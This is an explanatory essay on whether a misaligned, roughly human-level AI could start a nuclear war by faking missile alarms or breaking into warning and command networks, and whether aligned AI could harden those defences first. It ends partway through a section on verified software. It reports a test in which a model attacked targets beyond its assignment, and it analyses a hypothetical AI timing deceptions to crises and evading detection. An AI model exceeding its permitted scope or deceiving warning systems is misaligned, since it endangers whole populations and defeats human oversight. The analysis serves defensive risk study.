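# Could a weak AGI cause a nuclear catastrophe, or would AI-built missile defence and early warning stop it?

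## What is the nuclear-catastrophe story, and what is the reply to it?

A misaligned AI might do catastrophic harm by causing a nuclear war. A misaligned AI pursues aims its legitimate overseers would reject, while an aligned AI tries to do what they want. In the boldest stories of AI catastrophe, a superintelligence invents weapons nobody has thought of. In a more modest story, an AI about as capable as skilled people, with no missiles of its own, causes a nuclear war by fooling or breaking the systems states use to detect missiles and shoot them down.

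The reply is that if an AI of that ability can get past those systems, an aligned AI of the same ability, built a little earlier, could have designed better ones. These would already be in service when the misaligned AI arrived. Both arguments depend on how missiles fly, who watches for them, and why no nuclear power has yet fired a nuclear missile at another.

### Missiles, warning and deterrence

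An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Its flight has three phases:

- Boost, three to five minutes. The rocket engines burn and push the missile out of the atmosphere. The plume is hot enough for satellites to see.
- Midcourse, roughly twenty minutes. The engines have burned out, the missile has released its warheads, and they coast through space along with whatever decoys the attacker packed.
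- Terminal, about a minute or less. The warheads fall back through the air to their targets. Air drag slows the lighter decoys and gives them away.

A missile from a submarine near the coast goes through the same phases faster, and may arrive in ten to fifteen minutes.

Early warning consists of the satellites, radars and processing centres that detect a launch and report it to leaders. Infrared satellites detect the missile's exhaust plume within about a minute. Ground radars detect the warheads later, once they have climbed above the horizon. Officers compare the two because a fault or trick that affects an infrared sensor may not affect a radar. They then brief the head of state, who may have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. Early warning cannot stop an attack by itself. Missile defence consists of the sensors and interceptors meant to destroy missiles or warheads in flight,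 and it uses much of the same sensor data.

For most of the nuclear age, the great powers have relied on the second strike, which is retaliation by the nuclear forces that survive an attack, rather than on interception. A government that expects retaliation has a strong reason not to attack. To escape retaliation, it would have to begin with a nearly perfect counterforce strike, an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether a large technological lead could break deterrence, the attacker must find and destroy silos, mobile launchers, bombers and missile submarines at the same time, or knock out the command that would order the retaliation.

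Mobile launchers and submarines are hard to destroy because they hide and move. *AI and ISR* (ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) attributes their safety to a shortage of human attention, since there is more ocean, forest and sensor data than analysts can search in time. Machine learning is good at picking faint signals out of noise, so this protection may not last.

Still, a first strike would have to be almost perfect to prevent retaliation. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview with two security researchers published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses a first strike that is 95 per cent effective. The remaining 5 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do the United States unacceptable damage. If Russia had the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the New START treaty allowed it,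 5 per cent would be nearly eighty warheads. Some states also have systems designed to retaliate even when their command networks are down.

None of this makes war impossible, as Winter-Levy said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He says contests between nuclear states depend less on who has more weapons than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side is willing to run the higher risk. Deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to start a war, but it does much less to restrain a leader who sincerely believes that the other side has already started one.

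Such a belief is dangerous because of launch on warning, the policy of firing back after early warning detects an attack but before the attack lands. An enemy knows where missile silos are, so missiles left in them may be destroyed before they can be launched. The United States and Russia have both kept the option to launch on warning, which means a sensor report could trigger a real war. Cold War warning systems raised several false alarms, and each time people caught the mistake before anyone launched. They did so within nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order or prevent a launch.

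### How weak is a weak AGI?

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term people use loosely. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, quotes the definition in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable" tasks. This definition sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum, so it covers both a system slightly better than the average professional and one that outthinks all of humanity together.

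A weak AGI is at the bottom of that range. It does most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, or somewhat better, but is far from superintelligent. "Weak" refers to the quality of its thinking, not the amount. LawAI also repeats an image from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a country of geniuses in a datacenter, and asks what the Allies could have done in the Second World War with tens of millions of Oppenheimers. A million copies of a weak AGI would be a large workforce of good engineers. They could do far more work than one good engineer, but could not necessarily solve a problem that good engineers find insoluble.

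In late 2026 the strongest AI systems can work for hours on software and research problems, produce new mathematical proofs, and find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. People still choose most of the problems and check the results, and experts dispute whether any system already counts as AGI.

### The story in four premises

1. A misaligned weak AGI exists, and a nuclear war would serve its aims.
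2. It can bring about a launch. Either it makes an attack appear that is not there, so that a state retaliates against nothing, or it disables whatever would detect or stop a real attack, so that a real attacker goes ahead.
3. No defence that earlier AI has hardened stands in its way.
4. The war that follows is a catastrophe.

The nuclear-catastrophe story depends on the AI's aims, which are easy to overlook. A weak AGI runs on computers that need power stations, spare parts and repair crews, and a nuclear war would destroy much of all three. So the AGI must either have aims that a ruined world would serve, misjudge the damage, or see the people who might shut it down as a greater danger than the war. None of these is absurd. But an AI that wants to keep running has good reason to prefer less destructive methods, and anyone who tells the story should explain why this one doesn't.

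AI progress might also lead to nuclear war without any misaligned AI. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes a period in which capabilities change so fast that leaders no longer understand the strategic situation and make large errors while acting in ways that look reasonable. Better sensors and interceptors would address only part of this risk.

Faking an attack is a more direct route to a launch than disabling a defence. A deceived state that launches on warning has the missiles, the procedures and, as far as it can tell, a reason to use them. Disabling a defence does not itself cause a launch. Someone else still has to want to attack, notice that the victim is blind or unprotected, and believe that the victim's submarines will not retaliate. That belief would usually be mistaken, because submarines at sea do not depend on early warning to survive. Blinding a state's sensors could instead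 convince its leaders that an attack is about to begin, but the damage would then come from a false alarm, as it does with a faked attack. The story is therefore strongest when the AI fakes an attack, which is also when interceptors matter least.

Few people would dispute the last premise if the war is between Russia and the United States. The severity of the catastrophe would still depend on how many warheads arrive and who is in a shelter at the time. Switzerland has built bunkers for roughly its whole population, and cheap AI labour might let larger countries do the same.

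### The reply in three steps

1. An aligned AI of about the same ability, available earlier, could design early warning that is hard to hack or fool and missile defence that stops what does get launched.
2. Militaries would field those designs before the misaligned AI appears.
3. A misaligned AI that arrives late, and is no cleverer, would lose against them.

Together, the claims about design and fielding contradict premise 3, that no hardened defence stands in the way. Both must be true, because a design gives no protection until it is fielded. The claim that a latecomer would lose contradicts premise 2, that the AI can bring about a launch. Someone giving the reply can still accept premise 1, that a misaligned AI exists and would welcome a war. They can also accept premise 4, except that a missile defence that worked even in part would let fewer warheads through.

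Both the story and the reply depend on timing. An AI's lead is the time by which it is ahead of another AI in capability. The fielding time is how long it takes to go from a finished design to a system that is built, tested and in service. If the aligned AI has a two-year lead and a new radar network has a fielding time of ten years, the old radars will still be in service when the misaligned AI catches up.

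*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on how defence planners should think about AI, gives some support to the claim about design. In its example, an analyst in 2010 or 2015 has to forecast, from the pace of progress up to then, when science will solve problems such as protein folding. AI has since produced results that such an analyst would not have expected for generations. Weapons do become obsolete, as the U-boat did, and the paper also notes that ICBMs would make less sense in a world that had achieved the goals of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the programme that Ronald Reagan announced in 1983 to protect the United States from Soviet missiles.

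The comparison with protein folding is generous to AI-built missile defence, though. The AI systems learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and there is no comparable data on large nuclear attacks with which to train or test an interceptor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a pessimist about AI, raises a more basic objection. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the log of an online discussion from late 2021, he says that an AI weak enough to be safe but able to do world-saving work is like water that isn't wet. He thinks the power of the work makes the system dangerous, however narrow its method. He was talking about AI that does alignment research, but if he is right, the same applies to AI that makes nuclear missiles obsolete. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher in the same discussion, replied that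 not every AGI can destroy the world, since humans are general intelligences too.

Ngo's position seems easier to support than Yudkowsky's in the case of missile defence, because engineers can take a radar design apart, simulate it and test the pieces, which they cannot do with an inscrutable plan for the whole world. Yudkowsky's objection that optimists keep their imagined AI vague is harder to answer. He says they treat it as extremely strong when asked whether it can help, and as harmless when asked whether it is safe. People on both sides of the missile argument can make this mistake. Anyone who assumes that a misaligned AI could deceive several sensor networks at once should assume that the aligned one is just as capable. But an AI that could build a missile shield over a continent is probably not a weak AGI.

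In the other remark, Yudkowsky tests proposals to give an AGI a modest task by asking why people don't start on the task now, with humans. Governments have already had skilled engineers working on missile defence for decades, and no country has a shield that would stop a large attack. So an AI that merely matches those engineers' skill needs some other advantage, such as numbers, speed or lower cost.

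### Attacking a defence and building one

The reply sounds more convincing than it should when two meanings of "defeat" are confused. An AI can defeat a defence by attacking it. It might break into the software that processes radar data, feed false data into the warning network, or help a state get past a missile defence with countermeasures such as decoys or extra warheads. An AI can also defeat missiles by building a defence that stops them. The misaligned AI in the story only has to attack a defence, while the aligned AI in the reply has to build one.

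An AI good enough to break a missile defence isn't necessarily good enough to build a better one, because building is harder. An attacker studies a system that already exists and needs to find only one usable flaw. A builder has to anticipate the flaws, and then other people have to manufacture the interceptors, launch the satellites and train the crews. The two abilities may go together in software, where an AI that finds a bug can often write the patch, but that seems much less likely for a system that has to hit hundreds of warheads in space.

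The outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of a successful defence. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* similarly argues that deterrence has lasted because the means of defeating a second strike have been prohibitively expensive at the scale required, not because they are physically impossible. A large supply of cheap skilled labour could change these costs, but it could do so for both sides, and knowing that the two AIs are evenly matched does not tell us which side gains more.

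### Using up the opportunities

A broader form of the reply dates from at least 2022, when Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, argued that aligned AI systems can use up the opportunities a misaligned one would need, which he called consuming "free energy". Aligned systems would take the jobs misaligned systems could have done. They would make computers very hard to hack, either by improving the defences or, at worst, by getting into any vulnerable machine first. They would also improve the physical technology of armies and police forces so that a misaligned AI had no significant advantage over them. Christiano also expected AI to help states negotiate and enforce agreements that limit access to destructive technology. None of this required one developer to get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, which he thought unlikely.

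He was writing about military technology in general and made no claim about missile shields. His argument is related to the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that whatever a misaligned AI can do to gain influence, aligned AI with the same resources can do on people's behalf.

Christiano's argument fits some opportunities better than others. An aligned AI closes an opportunity immediately when it takes a job or corrects a mispriced share. A software patch can reach most machines in weeks, but a gap in missile defence stays open until somebody has built and tested hardware to fill it, even if an AI noticed it early. The argument is therefore much more reassuring about the computers that carry warning data than about the interceptors.

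In the same thread, a commenter who liked the idea of a more secure civilisation raised three worries about relying on it. The first was that an intelligent adversary attacks the weakest link rather than a random one, so the defender must do a great deal of work across the whole system for each increase in safety. This is a serious problem for interception, where the satellite, radar, software, data link and interceptor all have to work and an attacker can pick the one that is easiest to break. It is less serious for a faked attack, because the AI has to deceive every independent sensor that officers consult, and the best-protected one can expose the fraud. But if the data all pass through one processing centre, the AI can attack that centre instead of the sensors.

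The commenter's next worry was that great powers defend themselves against what other great powers might want to do to them. No great power wants to release a plague that kills everyone, so nobody builds defences good enough to stop one. States do fear one another's missiles and spend heavily on watching for them, but their usual opponent is a rival who would like to conceal an attack. A rival has little to gain from faking an attack of its own, since it would suffer the retaliation. An AI that wanted both sides to launch would have a motive to fake one, and a warning system that had done well against spies and jammers for half a century might have had little practice against that.

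The last worry was that sophisticated economies are fragile. Much of their sophistication serves to raise returns in peacetime, and long supply chains with few suppliers break easily under stress. An AI-designed warning network could far outperform today's and still depend on a couple of chip plants and launch sites for its replacement satellites. An aligned AI could anticipate this and plan for stockpiles and spare factories, but a defence ministry would have to pay for those factories to stand idle until a crisis.

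## Could a weak AGI fool or break early warning and nuclear command?

An AI that wanted to start a nuclear war by tampering with these systems could try to cause any of three mistakes:

- A false alarm, in which leaders believe that missiles are on the way when none are.
- A missed attack, in which missiles really are on the way and leaders don't find out in time.
- A wrong order, in which crews receive a launch order that no leader gave, or never receive one that a leader did give.

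### What would have to go wrong

For a false alarm to lead to war, fake evidence must get into the warning network, look right to officers who compare several sources, and hold up until the head of state decides. The main obstacle is the cross-check between infrared satellites and radars. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, calls this "dual phenomenology". At the time, the satellites and the newest coastal radar sent their data straight to NORAD, the US-Canadian command in Colorado that assesses missile warnings, and to three other command posts. Those three could therefore check NORAD's conclusions against the sensor data.

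Officers also had to agree at several levels before an alarm reached the president. From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 reached the next level, which brought in senior commanders. As of October 1980, no alarm had ever reached the level that involved the president.

For early warning to miss an attack, someone must be willing to launch one, and either every relevant sensor must fail to detect it or officers must dismiss the warnings they receive. Cutting a communications line wouldn't hide an attack discreetly, because NORAD sent constant filler messages so that the other posts would notice a dead line.

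However, protection against false alarms can make a missed attack more likely, because the more confirmation officers demand, the easier it is to make them dismiss a real warning. Hart and Goldwater praise the controllers who recognised bad data in June 1980, but note "an air of confusion" even after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong. They ask whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

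Forging a launch order is harder than taking over a communications line. In the United States, crews check an order against codes they keep under lock, and no single officer can launch a missile alone. Blocking a genuine order is also difficult because it can travel by many routes. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani says that American nuclear command and control has more than 150 systems. Winter-Levy adds that states use networks with different frequencies and software, some of which may not be digital. He thinks a cyberattack is more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. A delay might help a state that is hunting for the victim's mobile launchers, but it does little for an AI that has no attack under way.

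None of these checks on orders protects against a president who has been fooled. If a president orders a launch because they wrongly believe an attack is coming, the order is genuine, the codes are correct and the crews should obey. A false alarm therefore bypasses the best-protected part of the system, and it is also the mistake with the most historical evidence.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. The simulation came from software for testing NORAD's computers, and the staff couldn't immediately tell that it wasn't real. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president wasn't aboard.

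In November 1979, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, although the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the error to President Carter in a report that accompanied Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memorandum. Brown wrote that officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies within sixty seconds and conclusively rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different times, with three minutes of test data on the live system and eight minutes before NORAD was confident that there was no attack. Even eight minutes is less than the ten to fifteen minutes that a missile from a nearby submarine might take to arrive,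 but not by much.

Robert Gates, a former CIA director, tells a second-hand story in his memoirs that makes the episode sound closer to war. In his version, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, heard that 2,200 missiles were coming and was a minute from calling the president when another call cancelled the alarm. Brown's report is better evidence of what the warning system did, but the Gates story, if accurate, shows how quickly an unconfirmed alarm can reach someone who expects to recommend retaliation.

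The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 in the morning. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. SAC's controllers telephoned NORAD, where the staff saw no sign of a launch. SAC's display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display then showed submarine-launched missiles.

Hart and Goldwater trace the fault to a chip in the equipment that put NORAD's data into messages for the other posts. Those messages normally reported zero missiles, and the chip replaced some zeros with twos at random. The sensors and the computer that analysed their data were working correctly. NORAD ran the same configuration again to find the fault, and it produced another false alarm on 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day,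 reports that some SAC crews again started their engines. NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*, a news report from the time, says that each alert lasted three minutes.

NORAD then changed the format of its messages and added error checks. SAC told its duty officer to check NORAD's warnings against direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting the bombers. To prevent a repeat of the 1979 false alarm, NORAD also built a separate site for testing software. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes this site as one of the main corrections. These fixes dealt with known faults, but the GAO found in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

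On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, registered one missile launch from the United States and then four more. According to Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, later assessments blamed the alarm on sunlight reflecting on the satellite's infrared sensors. Data from other Oko satellites matched the warning, and the console gave it the highest level of reliability.

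Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm anyway, although he later said he had thought the odds were even. He had no confirmation from radar or telescopes. An attack with five missiles from a single base made little sense to him, and he thought the system couldn't technically justify such a high reliability rating. He had also spent weeks debugging its main computer. Chatham House puts the time available for checks at eight to fifteen minutes. Physics Today recounts that ground radar, which would have detected real missiles a few minutes after the satellites, showed nothing unusual.

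Petrov was probably not the only safeguard against a Soviet launch. Soviet forces were apparently prepared to launch under attack rather than on warning, and the alarm may have gone automatically to the General Staff, who knew how unreliable the new satellites were. But his decision did stop the alarm early, and a less sceptical officer might have passed it on as real.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian officers it looked like an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the warning crews never received the message. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The US military's European Command describes a few minutes of tension.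 The rocket was flying north, away from Russia, and officials soon recognised the mistake. A former CIA official has called this the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) questions that judgement.

### What a deliberate deceiver could have changed

People caught these errors partly because they were crude. In June 1980 the officers had three reasons to reject the warning: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. A weak AGI that knew what a Soviet attack should look like and had the same access as the faulty chip could have sent every post the same sensible pattern, leaving the missing sensor data as the only one of those reasons to reject the warning.

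The same applies to 1983, when Petrov was suspicious of an attack of only five missiles from one base. That was good judgement about a random fault, but an opponent who has read about Petrov can fake a large attack. Human judgement is therefore a weaker safeguard against a deliberate deceiver than the historical record suggests. Having another AI judge the alarm wouldn't obviously help either. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain that its assessment is right.

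The 1979 simulation is the closest of the four to a deliberate fake, since people had designed it to look like a real attack. It was still recognised as false within minutes, because it appeared only in NORAD's output and officers elsewhere could see the data coming directly from the satellites and radars. To fool them, an AI would have had to fake that data too, showing missiles in the right places at the right times on each type of sensor.

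How hard it is to fool early warning depends on whether its data sources are independent. Suppose an AI has a one-in-ten chance of faking the satellite data and a one-in-ten chance of faking the radar data. If it must succeed at each separately, it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of faking both. If all the data pass through one computer that the AI can control, the chance is back to one in ten. Petrov ran into this problem when he checked the other satellites and their data matched the false alarm.

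The 1995 alarm involved a real rocket, so no one had to hack a sensor. The safeguard that failed was an office procedure for passing on a notice. Such procedures might be much easier for an AI to disrupt than a radar network. But the AI would still need somebody to launch a suspicious rocket, and continued tracking would show where the rocket was going.

Unlike a faulty chip, an AI could also choose when to cause a false alarm. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive discusses, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. An AI could wait for both. It could also benefit from the deceived country's real reactions. American aircraft took off in 1979, and journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see an American alert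 and raise their own. An unnamed defence official could not rule out such a "chain reaction". In that case the AI would have to deceive only one country, because the other would be responding to real evidence of bombers preparing for war.

These four cases are a small sample, and a biased one, because an alarm that led to nuclear war would probably have left no one to investigate it. Officials also had an interest in reassuring people. Brown told Carter that the system was "fundamentally sound", but Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, said that such alarms were not rare and complained of complacency about them.

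The record makes it fairly plausible that an AI with access to one part of a warning network could cause an alert. There is much less support for the idea that it could keep the alarm convincing for ten minutes while officers consulted other sensors. How much harder that would be depends on how the data travel today, which governments keep secret.

### What AI cyber tests measure

A weak AGI would also need access to these systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, uses a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AI completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026 and in 6 of 10 in May. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time, even if AI had not improved. Still, even three successes show that AI can carry out a long attack on a network from start to finish.

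In September 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The framework's 2025 version reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and it is partly a decision about precautions. It does not mean that anyone has tested the model against a nuclear network.

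A later AISI result, reported in The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), may be more relevant. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, without being asked, it completed a simulated attack through a software supplier on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures reflect both ability and a tendency to exceed instructions, and a misaligned AI would need both.

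A simulated network is probably much easier to attack than a military one. The testers know that a path through it exists. The AI can reach the starting point, and it can fail seven times out of ten without anyone disconnecting it. A nuclear network may have no connection to the internet, and may use old or specialised equipment whose design the AI has never seen. Guards and locked rooms also restrict physical access. A success rate of 60 per cent in AISI's simulation therefore can't be converted into a chance of breaking into a nuclear command post, which could still be close to zero.

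Even isolated networks need software, spare parts and maintenance staff from outside, which is why the result about suppliers matters. An attacker also may not have to bring in a fake attack. In 1979 nobody broke into NORAD, and the false alarm came from a fake attack already in its own testing software.

Winter-Levy expects states to use AI to defend these networks too, and says they are probably among the best protected that states have. He still considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and thinks exploitable flaws almost certainly exist. His assessment seems right. The public evidence supports serious concern about access, but not any particular estimate of the odds.

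### An attack that nobody can rehearse

Winter-Levy and Lalwani give another reason to doubt that a cyberattack on nuclear command would work. An attacker needs to test its malware, but a test on the real network might look like the start of a first strike, so the attacker must use a model instead. The model can only be as good as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret system, so the attacker can't be confident that the real attack will succeed. Without that confidence, a government won't risk an attack, because failure could mean nuclear retaliation.

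This is a strong argument about governments, and most of it also applies to AI. A weak AGI can't work out how a secret network is wired by reasoning alone, and a million copies would have the same gaps in their knowledge. Winter-Levy also points out that such an operation would probably need persistent access to the network, which would give defenders time to discover the intruder.

But the last step of the argument holds only if the attacker fears retaliation, and an AI that wants a nuclear war doesn't. If its test looks like the start of a first strike and the victim launches, the AI gets the war it wanted. An AI that has another goal but doesn't mind a war would have less reason for caution than any government. In both cases, uncertainty makes the attack less likely to succeed but may not deter the AI from trying.

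The prospect of being caught might still restrain such an AI. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of causing a war. An AI that could make a hundred independent attempts without consequences would have about a 63 per cent chance of causing one. If its overseers catch it and shut it down after the first failure, the chance remains 1 per cent. An AI that expects only one attempt has a reason to wait until it is better prepared, but the defenders can also use that time to prepare. So the argument from rehearsal depends on people noticing failed attempts and tracing them to the AI rather than to a rival government.

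Winter-Levy and Lalwani were also considering a harder attack than the false alarm in the nuclear-catastrophe story. A state that wants to escape retaliation has to disable almost all of its enemy's command network at once and keep it disabled, while a false alarm only has to convince a few people for a few minutes. The AI still couldn't rehearse the deception on the real system, but it wouldn't need to be nearly as sure of success.

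A failed intrusion could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. Winter-Levy warns that anything resembling a cyberattack on nuclear command could start a spiral of escalation, since the victim may assume that missiles will follow. But officers who know that someone has tampered with their computers also have good reason to distrust an alarm. The danger is probably greatest if they discover the intrusion during a crisis, suspect a rival, and can't tell which of their systems still work.

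### Automated retaliation

Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to retaliate if an American strike destroyed the political leadership. Winter-Levy describes it as automatic, but the National Security Archive calls it semi-automatic. In the Archive's account, the system could act only under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

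Perimeter makes silencing nuclear command much less useful, because an attacker who cuts every link between the Kremlin and the missile forces may help meet one of the conditions for retaliation. This should discourage a state considering a first strike, but it could attract an AI that wants a war.

A system like Perimeter also makes some false alarms more dangerous. Normally a break in communications is a reason to pause and find out what happened. Under such a system it counts as evidence that the leaders are dead, and the decision to launch passes to a handful of officers who can't check with them. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy about relying on so few people and so much automation for launch orders. If a government removed those officers as well, an AI would only have to meet the machine's conditions to cause a launch, because there would be no officer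 like Petrov to question the readings.

Still, an AI could not trigger Perimeter just by cutting communications. It would also have to fake the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions, which different sensors can detect. And a leader who trusts Perimeter to retaliate has less need to launch on warning, so the system may have made ordinary false alarms less dangerous, though it also added a new risk.

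Britain deals with the same problem more slowly. Its missile submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens only after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may or may not order retaliation. An AI that jammed communications would leave Britain able to respond. It also would not force the commander into a quick mistake, because an undetected submarine has time to keep listening for signs that the country has survived.

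## Could AI make early warning hard to hack or fool?

People caught Cold War false alarms mostly because one source of data contradicted another. Engineers with an aligned AI could build on that protection by adding sensors that don't share weaknesses, spreading detection over more satellites, proving that critical software does what it should, finding flaws before an attacker does, and training machines to tell real launches from noise. Some of these ideas have much better evidence than others.

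### Sensors that fail for different reasons

Infrared satellites detect heat, while radars send out radio waves and time their echoes, so the two seldom make the same mistake at the same time. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a rocket plume to a satellite, but it returns no radar echo. Orbiting debris does return an echo, but satellites won't have detected a launch just before it appeared.

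The United States requires two different sources to confirm a missile attack before it retaliates, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. Russia had less information in 1995, when its radar detected the Norwegian research rocket and it had to work out whether a submarine had fired a missile. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) explains that Russian satellites could show that no missiles had left American silos, but couldn't reliably detect launches from submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific.

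Even good sensors give false alarms. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 US Strategic Command document that the Nautilus Institute obtained under freedom of information law. The document describes a trade-off between detection and false alarms that operators can adjust, and states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

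### How much is a second alarm worth?

The numbers in this example don't describe any real warning system. Suppose the chance of a real attack in a given window of time is one in a million. Each sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one window out of a thousand. A billion windows would then contain about 1,000 real attacks. The chance that an alarm is real is the number of real alarms divided by the total number of alarms.

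| What happens | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor raises an alarm | 990 | 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors raise alarms | 980 | 1,000 | about 50% |
| Two sensors raise alarms, but a shared software fault can trigger both in one window out of 10,000 | 980 | 101,000 | about 1% |
| The same shared fault, with sensors that give a tenth as many false alarms of their own | 980 | 100,010 | about 1% |
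| Three independent sensors raise alarms | 970 | 1 | about 99.9% |

When a second, independent sensor also raises an alarm, an attack is about 500 times more likely to be under way than after the first alarm alone. The fault shared by both sensors removes nearly all of that gain, even though it is rarer than either sensor's own false alarms. Making the sensors ten times more reliable hardly helps, because almost every false double alarm comes from the shared fault. Keeping the sensors independent therefore matters more than making them more accurate, and an AI that improved both but ran their data through the same new software could leave officers worse off than before.

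A hacker is also more dangerous than a random fault, because an attacker who controls the shared computer can choose when to trigger a false alarm. Suppose that during a crisis leaders already put the chance of an attack at one in a thousand. With the shared fault from the example, two alarms would raise that to about 91 per cent. This figure assumes that faults occur at random, so relying on it would be disastrous if a hacker had set off the alarms.

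Waiting for two alarms also raises the chance of missing a real attack. If each sensor independently misses 1 per cent of attacks, officers who insist on both alarms will miss about 2 per cent.

Hayes explains that in 2011 the American system used the same infrared satellites and ground stations for both the strategic warning that goes to the president and a faster regional warning for troops abroad. Regional commanders accepted more false alarms in return for speed. A cyberattack on the shared equipment could therefore have affected both warnings. The backups included two ground sites that could run in parallel and voice reports in case the data lines failed.

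A large workforce of AIs with competent engineering skills could usefully trace every chip, code library, clock signal and contractor that two supposedly separate channels have in common. This takes more patient labour than most organisations can supply, but it doesn't require superhuman insight.

But an American improvement would not make other countries' warning systems any safer. China is developing the ability to launch on warning, and the Jamestown Foundation warns that this exposes it to the kind of false alarms the United States and the Soviet Union had. An AI trying to start a nuclear war could target whichever nuclear state was easiest to fool. Hayes suggests that nuclear states should share their warning procedures with each other, which seems an easy way to start reducing this risk.

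### More satellites

The United States has relied on a small number of large warning satellites and is still buying them. The Star's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024) describes a nearly $15 billion programme for new infrared satellites in geostationary and polar orbits. *Inside America's Orbital Defense Shift* (Clarence Oxford, 2025) describes another American satellite programme, meant to predict a missile's path and pass the data to interceptors.

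A network of many cheap satellites would be harder to blind than a few expensive ones. Several satellites could also see each launch from different angles, and a reflection that looks like a launch from one angle will often look different from another. The 2011 instruction rated regional coverage as fully working only when two infrared sensors could see the whole area, because two views let operators locate a plume in three dimensions.

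However, a hundred satellites running the same software might count as only one sensor in the example above, since one flaw could make them all report false launches. Satellites from different builders, running different code, would be safer, but they would cost more and give engineers more software to maintain. The network would also need radars to check it. Some American radars date from the late 1970s and early 1980s, as CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* notes, although the military has upgraded them.

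### Software with a proof

Testing shows that a program works in the cases the testers tried. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program follows its specification in every case the proof covers.

One of the most thoroughly verified programs is seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, describes proofs that no program can gain more authority than the system's policy gives it or change data without the policy's permission. A hacker who takes over one program therefore can't reach beyond it except by sending messages the policy allows.

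DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this on Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 professional hackers attacked the original version and gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere they liked. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software on the mission computer in stages:

- They ran the old software on top of seL4.
- They split it into separate compartments with narrow links between them.
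- They rewrote the parts that handled communications, encryption and the mission in a safer programming language.
- They left the camera software, which they expected to have flaws, in a compartment of its own.

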